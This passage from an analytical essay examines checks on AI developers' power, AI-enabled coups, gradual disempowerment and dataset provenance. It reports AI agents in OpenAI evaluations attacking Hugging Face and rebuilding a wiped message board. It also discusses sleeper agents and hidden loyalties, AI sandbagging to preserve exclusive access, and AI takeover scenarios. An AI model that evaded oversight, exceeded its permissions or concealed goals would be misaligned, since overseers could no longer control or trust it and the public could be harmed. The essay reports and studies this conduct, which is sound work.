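But the evaluators can't order anything to stop. Anthropic has pointed to bank supervision as a model, and Rosenbacke and colleagues identify the parts its plan leaves out. A bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can also escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. AI companies, by contrast, choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic directly funds the work of the consulting firm Accenture and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic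 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

The power to stop those in control would not be enough if nobody dared to use it. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers over the bank, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The evaluators are also short of time. METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, roughly two to three months after the report. Anthropic had updated its leading models in the meantime. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work.

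To make such delays visible, Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review it had defined in advance. Neither number measures safety, since a long review can still be a bad one. They are looking for "review debt", their term for the backlog that builds up when a company starts on its next model before anyone has dealt with serious findings about the last one.

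### Lawsuits, pledges and laws

Courts can compel a company to act, but usually only after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The suit may make carelessness expensive, but it came after the attack, and a case like this can take years.

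Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had asked for more, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. A win would provide the kind of outside stop that is now missing. Filing the suit did not halt development, and the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that a law about business practices can be used to block it.

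Pledges are even weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In the United States, leading companies signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting that promise, so the accord may have had some effect. However, the companies still decide much of what the evaluators may see.

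Since January 2026, California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November. The law helps outsiders learn about developers' decisions and punish some failures, but it doesn't let the state block a model.

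The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission, from August 2026, to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a serious power over sales in Europe, but a developer could withdraw a model there and keep training and using it internally in the United States. The power will also be more credible once the Commission has used it against a leading developer and the courts have upheld its order.

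### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In their dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon each claimed to be restraining the other. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Critics of concentrated power worry about both because either could help a government dominate its own people.

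After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, which let the government bar its contractors from using the company's products. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each one in a different court.

A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August. It found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

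The courts conflict partly because the two laws are worded differently. The appeals court accepted that the law before the California court requires a bad motive but held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) does not. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent too. The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

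Both sides have a serious argument. Elected governments make the laws and direct the armed forces, so it is odd for a private supplier to decide which lawful operations may go ahead. But allowing "all lawful uses" leaves only the law to restrain the government, and the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible. If it doesn't, a supplier's refusal can be one of the few restraints left.

The ruling also gives the government a way to punish suppliers that refuse. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the ruling treated Anthropic's ability to influence a model as a risk, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. Every developer has some ability to influence its model because it trained it. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the decision would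 let any administration punish companies that fell out of favour. They also said that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the ruling stands, contractors may have to report their use of Claude on covered government work and stop that use if the Pentagon tells them to.

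Anthropic could withhold its agreement, but the government could penalize it for doing so, and a court could strike down one of the two penalties. These powers check both parties, but none of them lets the public decide how the government may use AI for surveillance or weapons.

### Two ways to lose responsibility

Even a strong court or regulator has to find someone to hold responsible. This can be hard when many people contributed to the harm, as with the missed tumour. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about governments. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish a person who knew nothing, and blaming everyone together lets each individual off lightly. Thompson proposed judging each person by what they contributed, and accepting ignorance or compulsion as an excuse only if it was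 genuine.

Andreas Matthias described a different obstacle in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and have enough control over it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that its maker could not predict and its operator could not prevent. Then nobody meets the conditions, even if the same person built and runs the machine.

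The Hugging Face incident had elements of both. Many teams at OpenAI worked on the training, evaluations and monitoring. No human directed the individual steps of the attack, so Matthias's reasoning seems to apply to them. But people chose to run the evaluations and decided how to isolate the agents. When OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using and restarted the evaluations, the agents built a new one within days. From then on, nobody at the company could fairly call such behaviour unforeseeable. The gap may therefore excuse a developer for one surprising act, but not for continuing to run the system afterwards.

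Descriptions of AI can hide these human decisions. "The agents broke in," for example, leaves out the engineers and executives. In July 2026 Tech Policy Press published a criticism of the United Nations panel, arguing that its wording removes human responsibility. The panel's September brief on the incident partly avoids this problem because it also covers what the engineers noticed in May and when they understood it. A full account would also include who decided to run the agents and who could have stopped them.

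### Whether huge mixed datasets make it worse

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's document on artificial and human intelligence, warns about the power a few companies hold over AI. It adds that the problem is worse because no single person can completely oversee the vast datasets these systems use. If that is right, pooling the whole world's data would increase unchecked power as well as any benefits.

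The factual part is true. Nobody can read trillions of words in hundreds of languages, and a developer may not know which documents caused a model's dangerous behavior. This makes both excuses easier, because more people contributed to the result and its makers can more plausibly say they didn't foresee it.

But responsibility doesn't require one person to inspect everything. A manufacturer is responsible for an airliner even though no individual checks every part. A developer decides what goes into the dataset, and it can keep records, search the data and test samples. Outsiders can examine parts of it too. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo relevant training data so that Apollo can test whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. Secrecy is usually what keeps outsiders from the data, and a company or a law could change that without making the dataset smaller. Contributors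 would also need a right to find out how a developer used their data before they could check anything.

Hassani (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* that data, algorithms and infrastructure are aspects of one indivisible whole, so blaming any single component for an outcome is a "category error". This is the idea of lost responsibility in its most extreme form. Even if he is right, and no one can say whether a biased loan decision came from the data or the algorithm, somebody at the bank still decided to use the system. Hassani himself advises organisations to give a project manager authority over the entire project and make that person accountable for the quality of the result, which would make the responsible person easier to find.

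Large mixed datasets make it harder to trace what caused a particular failure. They don't change who decided to train and release the model, and they give that person a reason to test it more thoroughly.

### How far "unchecked" is true

| Check | What it could do by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supervisor with power over training | No leading developer had named anyone outside who could stop a training run | Absent |
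| Boards and charters | Dismiss executives or halt a release, if staff and investors go along | Weak |
| Staff | Raise the alarm and sometimes stop a release, at some risk to their jobs | Has worked |
| Customers and rivals | Buy elsewhere or offer an alternative; very large customers can impose heavy costs | Weak |
| Outside evaluators | Examine systems and publish most findings, without power to stop anything | Weak as a stop, useful for finding problems |
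| Courts | Strike down a government penalty or order a company to pay for harm, usually late | Has worked against the government |
| Regulators and laws | Require disclosure in California; ask for a model's withdrawal from the market in Europe | Weak on training, little tested on release |

When AI companies release models, they face objections from staff, scrutiny from evaluators and, in Europe, a regulator with serious powers. Their decisions to begin a training run or use a new model inside the company are much closer to unchecked, because the developer controls almost every effective way to stop them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of that internal work, before any customer or regulator had a chance to refuse them.

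## Judging whether control could become lasting power

A company can train and use its models almost unchecked without having power over a whole society. That control would become lasting power only if a few people used AI to get their way despite everyone else's resistance, and the rest of society could no longer reverse the result. Nobody has done this, so the concern rests mostly on arguments about what very capable AI would make possible.

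### Why leaders need other people

Large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate, as 80,000 Hours points out. A ruler needs soldiers, tax collectors and a working population. Any of them can refuse, leave, work slowly or talk to a journalist, so even a dictator has to keep many people willing to cooperate.

Anyone in charge is restrained by needing other people's work, whether or not they ought to be restrained. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, then reversed the decision after staff threatened to leave. If AI systems could have done those employees' jobs, the threat would have been empty.

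In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build an argument on this.

1. To seize power or keep it, a leader needs many people to carry out orders.
2. Those people can refuse, which makes them a check.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work.
4. A leader with such AI would no longer need anyone who might refuse.

History supports the first two steps, though less strongly outside mature democracies. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, which Forethought attributes to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. An officer who doubts that anyone will join him is unlikely to attempt a coup. But coups elsewhere have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, and many armies have fired on crowds when ordered to. So AI would take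 away the most protection in the countries where this check now works best.

The third step is a forecast about AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons research and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. In April 2025 Forethought said that this was far beyond the systems of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but no state could yet run its army or civil service without people. Forecasts of when that might change depend heavily on how the question is framed. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about automating all occupations, they gave the same chance for 2116.

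### Whom the AI would obey

The fourth step depends on whose orders the AI follows. An army of robots that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better check than human soldiers, but Forethought identifies three things that could go wrong.

**Loyalty to a leader.** Institutions could openly build AI systems that put their leader's orders first, even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of Forethought's hypothetical cases, a government under military pressure hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first if they conflict.

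A developer could train a system that seems to serve the public but secretly serves one person, and that system could pass the loyalty on to the systems it helps build. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but those experiments don't show that a hidden loyalty would survive years of testing by an army looking for one.

**Exclusive access.** A few people could have AI far more capable than everyone else's. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, a government may merge them, or one developer may pull ahead by using AI to do AI research. Executives can also restrict access to a model for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

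Each problem makes the others more likely. An executive whose engineers are all obedient AI systems can ask for a hidden loyalty without any human employee finding out. Exclusive access makes the loyalty harder for outsiders to detect, and secretly loyal systems could preserve that access by doing worse work for everyone else. A common mistake in estimating the combined risk is to multiply separate guesses as if the problems were independent, which makes the estimate too low. In an invented example, if each problem had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. If the first raised the chance of each of the others to 50%, the chance of all three would be 2.5%, or twenty-five times as high.

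The argument doesn't assume a single leading developer, though the risk is higher if there is one. It also doesn't assume that anyone has solved the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers who have solved it could give an AI one person's goals, but if nobody has, a would-be ruler might stage a coup and then lose power to the AI.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Such states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, and they can imprison people who betray them. None of this works on software, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. But a ruler doesn't need that kind of loyalty from a program that reliably does what he says. The paper's argument is stronger if the AI is unreliable, because he would then have replaced people he knows how to bribe and threaten with systems he can't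 understand, and he would depend on the few technicians who can alter them.

### How many AI workers one developer could run

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one developer could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system, each able to do a person's work. A copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, 4.9 times as many as the average American worker's 1,800 or so. The copies would therefore equal roughly 5 to 50 billion human workers, and the upper figure is about six times the world's population.

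But the same report also gives a much wider range, which starts at 5 million workers. Nearly all of the difference comes from uncertainty about how much computing it takes to match a human brain. Forethought uses estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the largest is ten thousand times the smallest. The calculation is

number of copies = total computing power ÷ computing power per copy.

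Both ends of the wide range imply the same total, about 10²³ operations per second, which gives the following results.

| Operations per second to match one brain | Copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

The estimate of "1 to 10 billion copies" holds only if matching a brain takes fairly little computing power. The developer's total computing power is also uncertain. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the developer would need the equivalent of 100 million of them to reach the assumed total. That is nearly sixty times Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

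The calculation also assumes that AI gets as much work out of each operation as a brain does, and that the developer uses all its chips to run copies, leaving none for training or customers. Running the copies faster doesn't increase their total output. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never sleeps does thirty working days' thinking in a day, but the developer can run only a tenth as many copies as it could at human speed. Greater skill would raise the output, perhaps tenfold or more, according to Forethought.

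At the low end, one company would have five million AI workers, a very large staff but still fewer than the roughly 20 million people worldwide who work full time in research and development. Forethought says such systems could outnumber the world's researchers "by orders of magnitude" in military research, hacking and strategy. Five million could do so only if the company put most of them into one of these much smaller fields.

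Even 50 billion AI workers could not patrol a street without robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but someone still has to build the robots. The size of the AI workforce therefore matters less to the argument about coups than whether armies and governments have replaced their people with AI.

### Slower routes through income and government

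People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People visibly influence these systems by voting and shopping. The systems' dependence on human work also gives people influence, but this is easier to overlook because the dependence has always been there.

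People earn wages and spend them, so businesses make what people want. If AI does most of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI and the data centres. People might still live well on investments or government payments while having less and less influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

Governments similarly depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education and wider political rights partly to the state's need for skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to provide either. The essay series *Intelligence curse* argues that states and companies would no longer have an incentive to care about ordinary people. The name recalls the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect citizens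 whose taxes they don't need. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If the analogy holds, the condition of a country's institutions before the AI revenue arrives matters a great deal.

This account doesn't require anyone to want power. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and those that hold out lose business. Kulveit and colleagues also think that much of the influence could pass to AI systems rather than to a few people. Their argument therefore better supports the claim that most people could lose influence than the claim that whoever controls AI will rule. Anyone citing it for the second claim needs a further reason to think the owners would stay in charge.

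Income is the easiest part of this to measure. American workers received 63.9% of the value they produced in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Their share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). An earlier official release gave 52.8% for the second quarter, but the data were later revised, so the two figures don't show a recovery. Another measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6% in the same quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which it is below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

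The decline has recently been faster than usual. The 1947 series fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points a year between early 2000 and late 2026. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, shows that the share fell by 1.6% of its own value over the latest year. That is about 0.9 percentage points, roughly double the average.

This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. The share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Some of the income that doesn't go to workers doesn't go to owners either. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), the economist Ray Perryman notes that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income covers worn-out equipment and about 10 cents goes to taxes. After allowing for both, he finds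 that profits, interest and rents rose from about 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6% recently. Kulveit and colleagues described labour's share as stable at around 60% for over a century, but they used a different dataset, so the gap between 60% and 53% doesn't measure the effect of AI.

Rising wages would not refute the argument either. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Because the theory allows wages to rise for years before they fall, it is hard to test until late in this process.

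### What people read and what officials can refuse

Control over information could make the other routes harder to resist. Suppose a company wants a merger that would give it most of a country's computing power, and tens of millions of voters ask its AI assistant whether the merger is a good idea. Slightly favourable answers could influence many of them without any single answer looking wrong. 80,000 Hours notes that such a bias could arise by accident if nobody thought carefully about what the training rewarded.

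People can compare assistants from different companies, and they may be harder to persuade than the argument assumes. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied route and doubts that it would be enough on its own. It matters more when combined with the others, because people must understand what is happening before they can organise against it.

AI can already replace some human cooperation in surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of watching people on a large scale. A secret police force that once needed thousands of informers and clerks can do more with fewer of them, so fewer people can warn a target or leak a file. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) raise the related concern that automated administration removes officials' discretion. A clerk can quietly delay an unjust eviction, but software that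 processes every case the same way won't, unless someone designs it to.

### Why power might stay spread out

Power is more widely spread today than in these scenarios. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours. People who have power now, including voters and the media in democracies, will try to keep it. AI may also turn out to be less capable than the argument requires, and a would-be dictator may not trust it.

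Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only the feedback that makes matters worse. The society they model slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in real societies, movements, strikes and political conflict can slow a technology or change its direction. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

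Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that the pressures reinforce one another. For example, a government might try to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against the protection. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would, so Jedlička is right that the slide isn't inevitable. But strikes work only while employers still need the strikers, so people would have to act before AI had taken over most of the work, when the danger would still look speculative.

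A related objection is that no developer has a decisive lead. Several American laboratories are close competitors, and the best open-weight models trail by only a few months. But the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lag equals six months of progress at the earlier pace. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, it would equal two and a half years.

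*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or company could use a temporary lead to claim unexploited sources of power and make its dominance permanent. Wealth is one possible route. A company that began with 1% of the world's income and doubled it every year, while everyone else's stayed the same, would earn more than the rest of the world combined after seven years. This assumes that no rival caught up during that time and no government taxed the company heavily or broke it up. Close competition today is good evidence against an immediate takeover, but weaker evidence against one during a period of much faster progress.

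*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises an objection that applies to every route: evidence for one step doesn't establish the steps after it. People might hand important decisions to AI and still be able to reverse them, replace the system or change the rules.

This objection is correct, and most of the evidence concerns only the early steps. Stead and Hobbs describe how the ways of restoring influence could fail. Dictators have fallen because their generals turned on them, the population stopped cooperating, a rival country defeated them, or they died. AI could replace the generals and the workers, keep the country ahead of its rivals, and go on enforcing a ruler's values after his death. Each of these is possible in principle, but nobody has observed any of them. Concentrated control is therefore not proof of permanent rule. That doesn't justify delaying prevention, because proof of the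 last step would arrive only once the loss was permanent.

### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Some people who take these dangers seriously still want fewer developers. A developer without competitors can spend longer on safety tests, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help design a biological weapon.

The disagreement depends on whether one developer's failure is enough to cause disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 10% chance of becoming reckless or corrupt. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, but the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Five developers are more dangerous than one if a single failure is enough, as it might be with a pathogen. They are much safer than one if the other four can stop the one that fails, as they might if it tried to take over a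 government. Real developers share suppliers, methods and commercial pressures, so they are more likely to fail together than independent developers would be.

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that misuse could be catastrophic but rejects concentration as the remedy. He sees safety as the correction of errors, and argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Secretive laboratories make that harder. Konwinski cites a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its answers to people who seemed to be training competing models. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system" and objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make, even though it dropped the policy after criticism.

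Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons, where independent scientists could work with frontier-scale computing and the best models. This would help researchers find flaws they can repair, but it would do less to protect against a weapon that someone needs to use only once. Konwinski admits that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so it would be more a source of scrutiny and new ideas than a rival power.

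Forethought suggests that developers make general abilities, such as political analysis, public wherever possible. They would share dangerous abilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and legislators from different parties, and keep records of how anyone used them. This would prevent exclusive access without giving every customer an AI that can design weapons.

Merging the leading American developers into a single national project would be the hardest test of the case for concentration. It could end the domestic race, fund more safety work and better protect the weights from foreign spies. But nobody outside the project would understand the technology well enough to look for hidden loyalties, and the project's own AI auditors might share them. The project would face no competitive pressure to sell its best models. The government and the army would depend on one supplier, so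 a single flaw could affect all their systems at once.

Forethought concludes that the risk of a coup counts against a merger, but accepts that other dangers might justify one. If they do, it wants courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to supervise the project, and several companies to sell access to its models. 80,000 Hours warns that competitors may take greater risks if they expect the winner to control everything. It also warns that stricter government supervision can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

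Some people go further and argue that a human dictatorship might be a lesser evil than an AI takeover. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post summarizing Forethought's report, one reader supposed that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. On those assumptions, a human takeover that prevented an AI takeover would be better whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

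The reply from Forethought's side was that someone staging such a coup would have to give AI systems great power while removing the people who could supervise them. If q is the chance that the AI then takes over anyway, the expected loss from the coup is

q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.9q.

If the chance of an AI takeover without a coup is 20%, the coup is better only if q is below about 11%, so the coup would have to nearly halve the risk even though it removes human supervision. The 10% figure is also only an assumption, and the post's author thinks rule by one person might be worse than an AI takeover. Some precautions don't require choosing between the two risks. For example, an audit for hidden loyalties can reveal both a human plot and an AI with its own goals.

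### What would change the assessment

Nearly all the evidence in this debate is conditional reasoning or historical analogy. Coups, oil states and past automation show how power has depended on people, but no society has ever been able to manage without human workers and soldiers. The few direct observations are the sleeper-agent experiments, cheaper surveillance and the decline in labour's share of income, which also has other causes. They make it reasonable to take the danger seriously, but they can't support a precise probability.

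The most important sign to watch for is armies and police forces using machines in place of people who could refuse an order. The argument that control of AI could become lasting power would be stronger if a country deployed large autonomous forces that one person can command. It would be weaker if armies bought from several independent suppliers, divided command among many officers and showed in exercises that the machines do not carry out illegal orders.

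Hidden loyalties are easier to study in advance. One team can plant a secret goal in a model, and another can look for it without being told what it is. If auditors keep finding such goals as models improve, hidden loyalties are less of a concern, but if they start missing them, a clean audit of a real system is little evidence that it has no secret goal.

Another useful measure is the gap between developers' private models and everyone else's, though outsiders need access to measure it. The argument would be stronger if the lead grew for a year or more after AI took over most AI research, and weaker if rivals kept catching up.

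For the slower routes, analysts should compare labour's share of income across a whole business cycle and between industries that use AI heavily and those that don't. A recovery in that share while AI use keeps growing would be good evidence against the argument. Public finances may give a clearer signal. If AI companies come to supply most of a government's revenue, analysts should check whether that government still spends money on people whose work and taxes it no longer needs.

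## Finding out whose data is in the pool

People who say the benefits of AI spread widely usually assume that AI already learns from the whole world's data. Testing this requires choosing what to count, working out whose data it is, and comparing each group's share with a standard. Most of the content in public datasets comes from organisations in a few parts of the world. The developers of the leading models disclose too little about their training data for anyone to test it the same way.

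### Choosing what to count

Suppose a collection has one English dataset of a billion words and nine datasets in African languages of a million words each. African languages make up 90% of the datasets but less than 1% of the words. The word count gives a better idea of what a model mostly learns from than the dataset count, which shows how many projects people have undertaken. For recordings, the equivalent is hours of speech or video.

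Quality can also vary by language within a dataset. Native speakers may have written the text in one language, while the text in another is unchecked machine translation. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) therefore recommends assessing each language separately.

A dataset may represent people who neither produced it nor hold the rights to it. If a Danish university builds a speech dataset from Nigerian videos on YouTube, the speakers are Nigerian and the producer is Danish. The uploaders usually own the videos, and YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to collect them. An audit that recorded only the university's address would count the whole dataset as European.

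### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

The broadest count of public datasets comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined 3,916 datasets from 1990 to 2024, created by 659 organisations in 67 countries. They traced each dataset by hand to its original sources, because people often repackage datasets and leave out the licence. They also recorded where each organisation has its headquarters.

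| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Content from organisations in North America and Europe | 93% | 61% | 60% |
| Content from organisations in Africa and South America | under 0.2% | under 0.2% | under 0.2% |
| Gini coefficient for creators' countries | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction from a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

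The content shares are measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) for text and in hours for speech and video. The text figures cover only datasets used to adjust a model after its initial training, not the much larger amount of web text it learns from first.

The figures also describe the organisations that produced the datasets, not the people represented in them. Asian organisations account for 39% of the speech hours, mostly because of YODAS, a single dataset of YouTube recordings in many languages, and much of that speech isn't Asian.

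The last row of the table covers rights. Only a quarter of the text datasets have a non-commercial licence, but nearly all of the text comes from sources with their own restrictions. Often a model from OpenAI or another company generated some of the text, and the company's terms forbid using the output to build a competing model. YouTube supplies about 70% of the hours of speech and video. People who upload videos give Google, YouTube's owner, a licence that may cover training AI. Google may therefore be free to use recordings that its rivals can't, though the courts haven't settled how far such terms bind anyone.

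### How growth can hide unchanged inequality

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every country has the same amount of data and approaches 1 if one country has everything. It equals the sum of the differences between each pair of countries, divided by the number of countries times the total amount of data.

Suppose five countries have 80, 10, 5, 5 and 0 hours of recordings. The ten differences add up to 330, so the coefficient is

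330 ÷ (5 × 100) = 0.66.

If every country doubles its recordings, the differences and the total both double:

660 ÷ (5 × 200) = 0.66.

The pool is twice as large and just as unequal. If the fifth country then contributes its first hour, the number of countries represented rises from four to five, but the coefficient falls only to 0.65.

Something similar has happened with real datasets. By 2024, the audited datasets covered more than 600 languages and had creators from more than 60 countries, far more than a decade earlier. But Longpre and colleagues found no significant improvement since 2013 in how evenly the data was spread across creators' countries. For languages, the only improvement was that text became more evenly spread across language families. Video did become somewhat less concentrated by country, and with only 104 video datasets, a modest but real improvement could easily fail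 to reach statistical significance.

Scientific data has a similar history. Turchetti (2026) reports in *A world of data in a few hands* that access to research data has broadened since the 1990s, but that connections have grown even faster among groups that were already sharing data.

The Gini coefficient can mislead in two ways. Leaving out countries that have no data in the pool makes the distribution look more equal. Without the fifth country, the first example gives 0.575 instead of 0.66, so two coefficients are comparable only if they cover the same list of countries. The coefficient also ignores population, so it would reach zero only if every country supplied the same amount of data, including countries as different in size as Iceland and India.

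Comparing each group's share of the data with its share of a population solves the second problem. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) does this by language for 600 chatbot conversations from a large public collection. English accounted for 25.9% of internet users but 76.3% of the conversations, about three times its proportionate share. Chinese accounted for 19.4% of users but 1.8% of the conversations, less than a tenth of its proportionate share.

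The coefficient also works for individuals. Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record themselves reading sentences, has 6,654 contributors to its Pashto collection. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) gives a coefficient of 0.941 for their contributions, so a small number of people supplied most of the recordings. More hours from the same people would make the collection larger without representing many more Pashto speakers.

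### What a newer count adds

In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) recorded which countries each dataset represents and where its producers work. They used language models to extract this information from papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computational linguistics, and checked samples by hand. This produced 13,462 records of papers that introduced or extended a dataset.

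Only 18% of the records contain explicit evidence of which country the data represents. Among these, the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36% of links between records and countries, while 39 of 197 countries have no records. Coverage is even sparser for particular tasks, such as translation or answering questions, and 79% of the 5,910 possible country-task pairs have no dataset.

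For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to judge, most datasets about the country came from foreign institutions. Chinese institutions helped produce 75% of the datasets about China, but Nigerian institutions helped produce only 22% of those about Nigeria, and Egyptian institutions 11% of those about Egypt.

Language is a poor substitute for country in such counts. Angolans and Mozambicans also speak Portuguese, but Brazil and Portugal together account for about 69% of the country links in Portuguese-language records.

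It's hard to say whether data has become more evenly spread since the 2024 audit. Nwatu and colleagues make no claims about trends, because their search may have found datasets from some periods more reliably than from others. They also counted papers, whereas the audit's shares are of words and hours, so the difference between their 36% for five countries and the audit's 93% for two continents isn't evidence of a more even spread. A country with no records may have datasets that nobody published in this archive or labelled by country. The newer count shows that coverage is still very uneven on a different measure, but someone would have to repeat one of the counts under the same rules to find a trend.

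### What developers disclose about their own data

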